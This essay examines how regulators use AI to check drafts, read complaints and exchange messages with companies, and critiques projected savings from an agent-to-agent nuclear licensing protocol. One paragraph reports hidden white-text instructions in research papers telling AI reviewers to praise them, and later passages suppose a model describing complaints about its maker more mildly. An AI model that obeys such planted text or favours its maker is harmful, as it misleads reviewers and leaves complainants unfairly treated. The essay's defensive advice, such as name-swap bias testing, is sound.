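The Social Security Administration, which decides US disability claims, uses software called Insight to check draft decisions for about 30 kinds of possible error. For instance, it can flag a draft that cites a nonexistent occupation code or suggests jobs that demand more than the draft says the claimant can do. Insight checks every draft that staff run through it, whereas the veterans' programme read one in 20, and it leaves corrections to the writer. The agency could build it only because it had spent years recording its errors in a consistent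 form. Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of Insight's effect on decisions.

Insight dates from the 2010s, and language models could now look for a much wider range of problems, such as a failure to answer one of the complainant's arguments. Checking drafts may be a safer use of AI than writing them. If the software misses an error, the decision is no worse than it would have been without the check, as long as the writer has not come to rely on it. False alarms waste time, however, and staff will stop reading the flags if most are wrong.

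### When both sides use AI

Complainants also use AI, which can cancel out the time an oversight body saves with its own software. Suppose a ten-page complaint takes half an hour to read, and chatbots lengthen the typical complaint to 40 pages, which would take two hours. The body then buys summarising software that cuts the reading time by three-quarters. The officer again spends half an hour on each complaint, but now reads a summary instead of the complainant's own account, and nobody may notice if it omits an important paragraph.

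Submissions can also include text written to influence the software. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions, some in white text on a white background, telling AI reviewers to praise the papers. A company could do the same in its reply to a regulator. Software should therefore treat everything in a submission as evidence, not instructions, and officers should see the same text that the model receives.

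Structured forms avoid much of this contest, since a field for the date of a refusal has no room for 40 pages. The ICO needs a language model only for emails, because complaints sent through its web form arrive as data that ordinary software can use. US tax returns give an idea of the possible savings. Processing a paper return cost $8.65 in 2024, compared with $0.23 for an electronic one, according to figures cited by Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*. The gap would be narrower for complaints, which contain more narrative and fewer numbers than tax returns. A good form would collect the facts that staff always need in separate fields, limit the length of the narrative and offer telephone help to people who can't use the form.

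Machine-readable information from agencies can also help the public. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) asks Congress to make US agencies publish, at least every quarter, machine-readable logs of the requests they receive. Each entry would show the subject, the result and any exemption the agency used. A person's chatbot could then find documents an agency had already released. An AI oversight body could publish its decisions in the same way, so people could see the outcomes of earlier complaints about a system.

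### Agents on both sides of a nuclear licence

Dave and colleagues, most of them at Argonne National Laboratory, propose replacing much of the correspondence between a regulator and a company with messages between their AI agents. Their example is the approval of new reactor designs in the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends companies thousands of formal questions. Existing AI tools, such as the US patent office's search assistant, work inside one organisation. Dave and colleagues argue that much of the delay arises between organisations, because each question goes through drafting, management review and formal filing, which typically takes 60 to 90 days.

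Under the protocol, each agent may send only certain types of message, such as a request for information or a formal question. Every message goes into a permanent log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The sender labels confidential content and must give a legal ground for withholding it. Agents can settle factual queries on their own, but an official must sign anything binding, including each formal question.

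The demonstration was a mock review of monitoring software for a sodium test loop. In one exchange, the regulator's agent asked for the software's error settings, then its detection times, and received both answers in under two minutes. In another, the company's agent said that nobody had independently checked its test reports, so the regulator's agent drafted a formal question for a person to approve. The exchange stopped there because people would have to prepare the answer.

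Dave and colleagues project from this pilot and an analysis of 1,236 regulatory documents that a design review would cost 50% to 77% less and take 15 months instead of 42. The table shows the inputs and savings in their middle scenario.

| Type of question | Share of 4,000 questions | Hours each | Work the agents take over | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 12% | 2 | 95% | $0.2 million |
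| Standard | 24% | 12 | 85% | $2.4 million |
| Complex | 57% | 120 | 72% | $48.8 million |
| Novel | 7% | 240 | 55% | $9.5 million |

The projected saving of 68% follows almost entirely from the rates in the fourth column, which Dave and colleagues estimated themselves. Weighted by hours, those rates average about 69%. The studies they cite in support measured consultants and programmers, and one found that consultants worked only 25% faster. The exchange that the pilot completed resembles the routine and standard questions, which account for less than 5% of the saving. Most of the rest depends on complex engineering analysis, which the pilot did not attempt.

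The model's assumptions also favour the protocol over ordinary AI tools, which save 28% in the same scenario. Agents that use the protocol have higher automation rates in the model, even for work inside each organisation. If the protocol and ordinary tools had the same internal rates, and the protocol removed all the work between organisations, it would save about 53%. That is still a large advantage, but it assumes that officials spend no time on the exchange.

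The protocol is projected to save only about 246,000 of the two million hours of work that went into NuScale's design application, or 12%. That saving gives little support to the claim that similar protocols could save the US economy $210 billion to $330 billion a year.

The timetable is more informative because it depends on how fast experts can read. In the model, experts review three drafts a day on novel questions and 12.5 on complex ones. The review lasts 15 months no matter how much work the agents take over. If the experts reviewed half as many drafts a day, the same formulas would give about 20 months, more than the 18 months a presidential order now allows.

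An AI oversight body could still adopt the permanent log, which would show which side had caused a delay. But unlike a licence applicant, which gains from answering quickly, a company facing a complaint may gain from delay. Its agent could answer every question within seconds and still supply nothing useful.

### Regulators that use the models they regulate

The ICO now uses an OpenAI model, running on Microsoft's servers, to read the complaints it receives. It also supervises how both companies use personal data in the UK, and some of the complaints may be about OpenAI. In early 2026 the ICO was questioning developers of large AI models about data protection, but it did not name them.

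Money is unlikely to give the supplier much influence. At the prices in the ICO's record, reading 5,700 emails a month would cost about $100, even if each were several thousand words long. If OpenAI withdrew the model, the regulator could switch to another or go back to the 9.5 staff. The regulator would depend on the supplier much more if the same model also drafted decisions, because it could not easily replace any drafters it had let go. It might then hesitate to order the supplier to withdraw its model.

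The other danger is that a model might describe complaints about its maker more mildly than complaints about a rival, perhaps without anyone having intended it. The ICO could test for this by taking a few hundred real complaints, swapping the company names and comparing the results. It could also give complaints about the model's supplier to people or to another company's model. Running an openly available model on its own computers would keep complaints away from the supplier and prevent a sudden withdrawal, but would not remove a bias that the maker had trained in. Dave and colleagues analysed their documents this way, with a model also made by OpenAI.

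The UK already uses disclosure as a safeguard. In its record, the ICO names the model, the contractors and the risks, and says that complaints are not used to train the model. It does not mention that it supervises the model's maker, and it gives no error rate, though both would fit in a paragraph. It also says that people cannot appeal against the automation because the software makes no decisions, which is reasonable as long as officers compare each case with the original email.

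A right to human review becomes important once software influences the outcome. Since February 2026, UK law has let organisations leave more kinds of significant decision to software alone, as long as those affected can contest the result and have a person intervene. It is unclear whether closing someone's complaint would count as a significant decision. Either way, an oversight body could promise a human review to anyone whose complaint it closes with the help of AI, and give the reviewer the original papers without the model's summary. To make this review possible, logs should record the model version, the text it received, what it produced and what the officer changed.

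As with declined complaints, people should decide a random sample of the software's cases again without first seeing its decisions. The State Department's pilot called for a random sample of about 2.5% of the model's decisions. The same share of the ICO's 5,700 automated cases a month would be about 143. If people found no errors in those 143, the true error rate could still be about 2%, or over 100 cases a month, so the body would need to combine several months of samples before relying on the result. Cases involving a supplier should have their own, larger sample. Somebody outside the body should publish how often the people and the software disagree.
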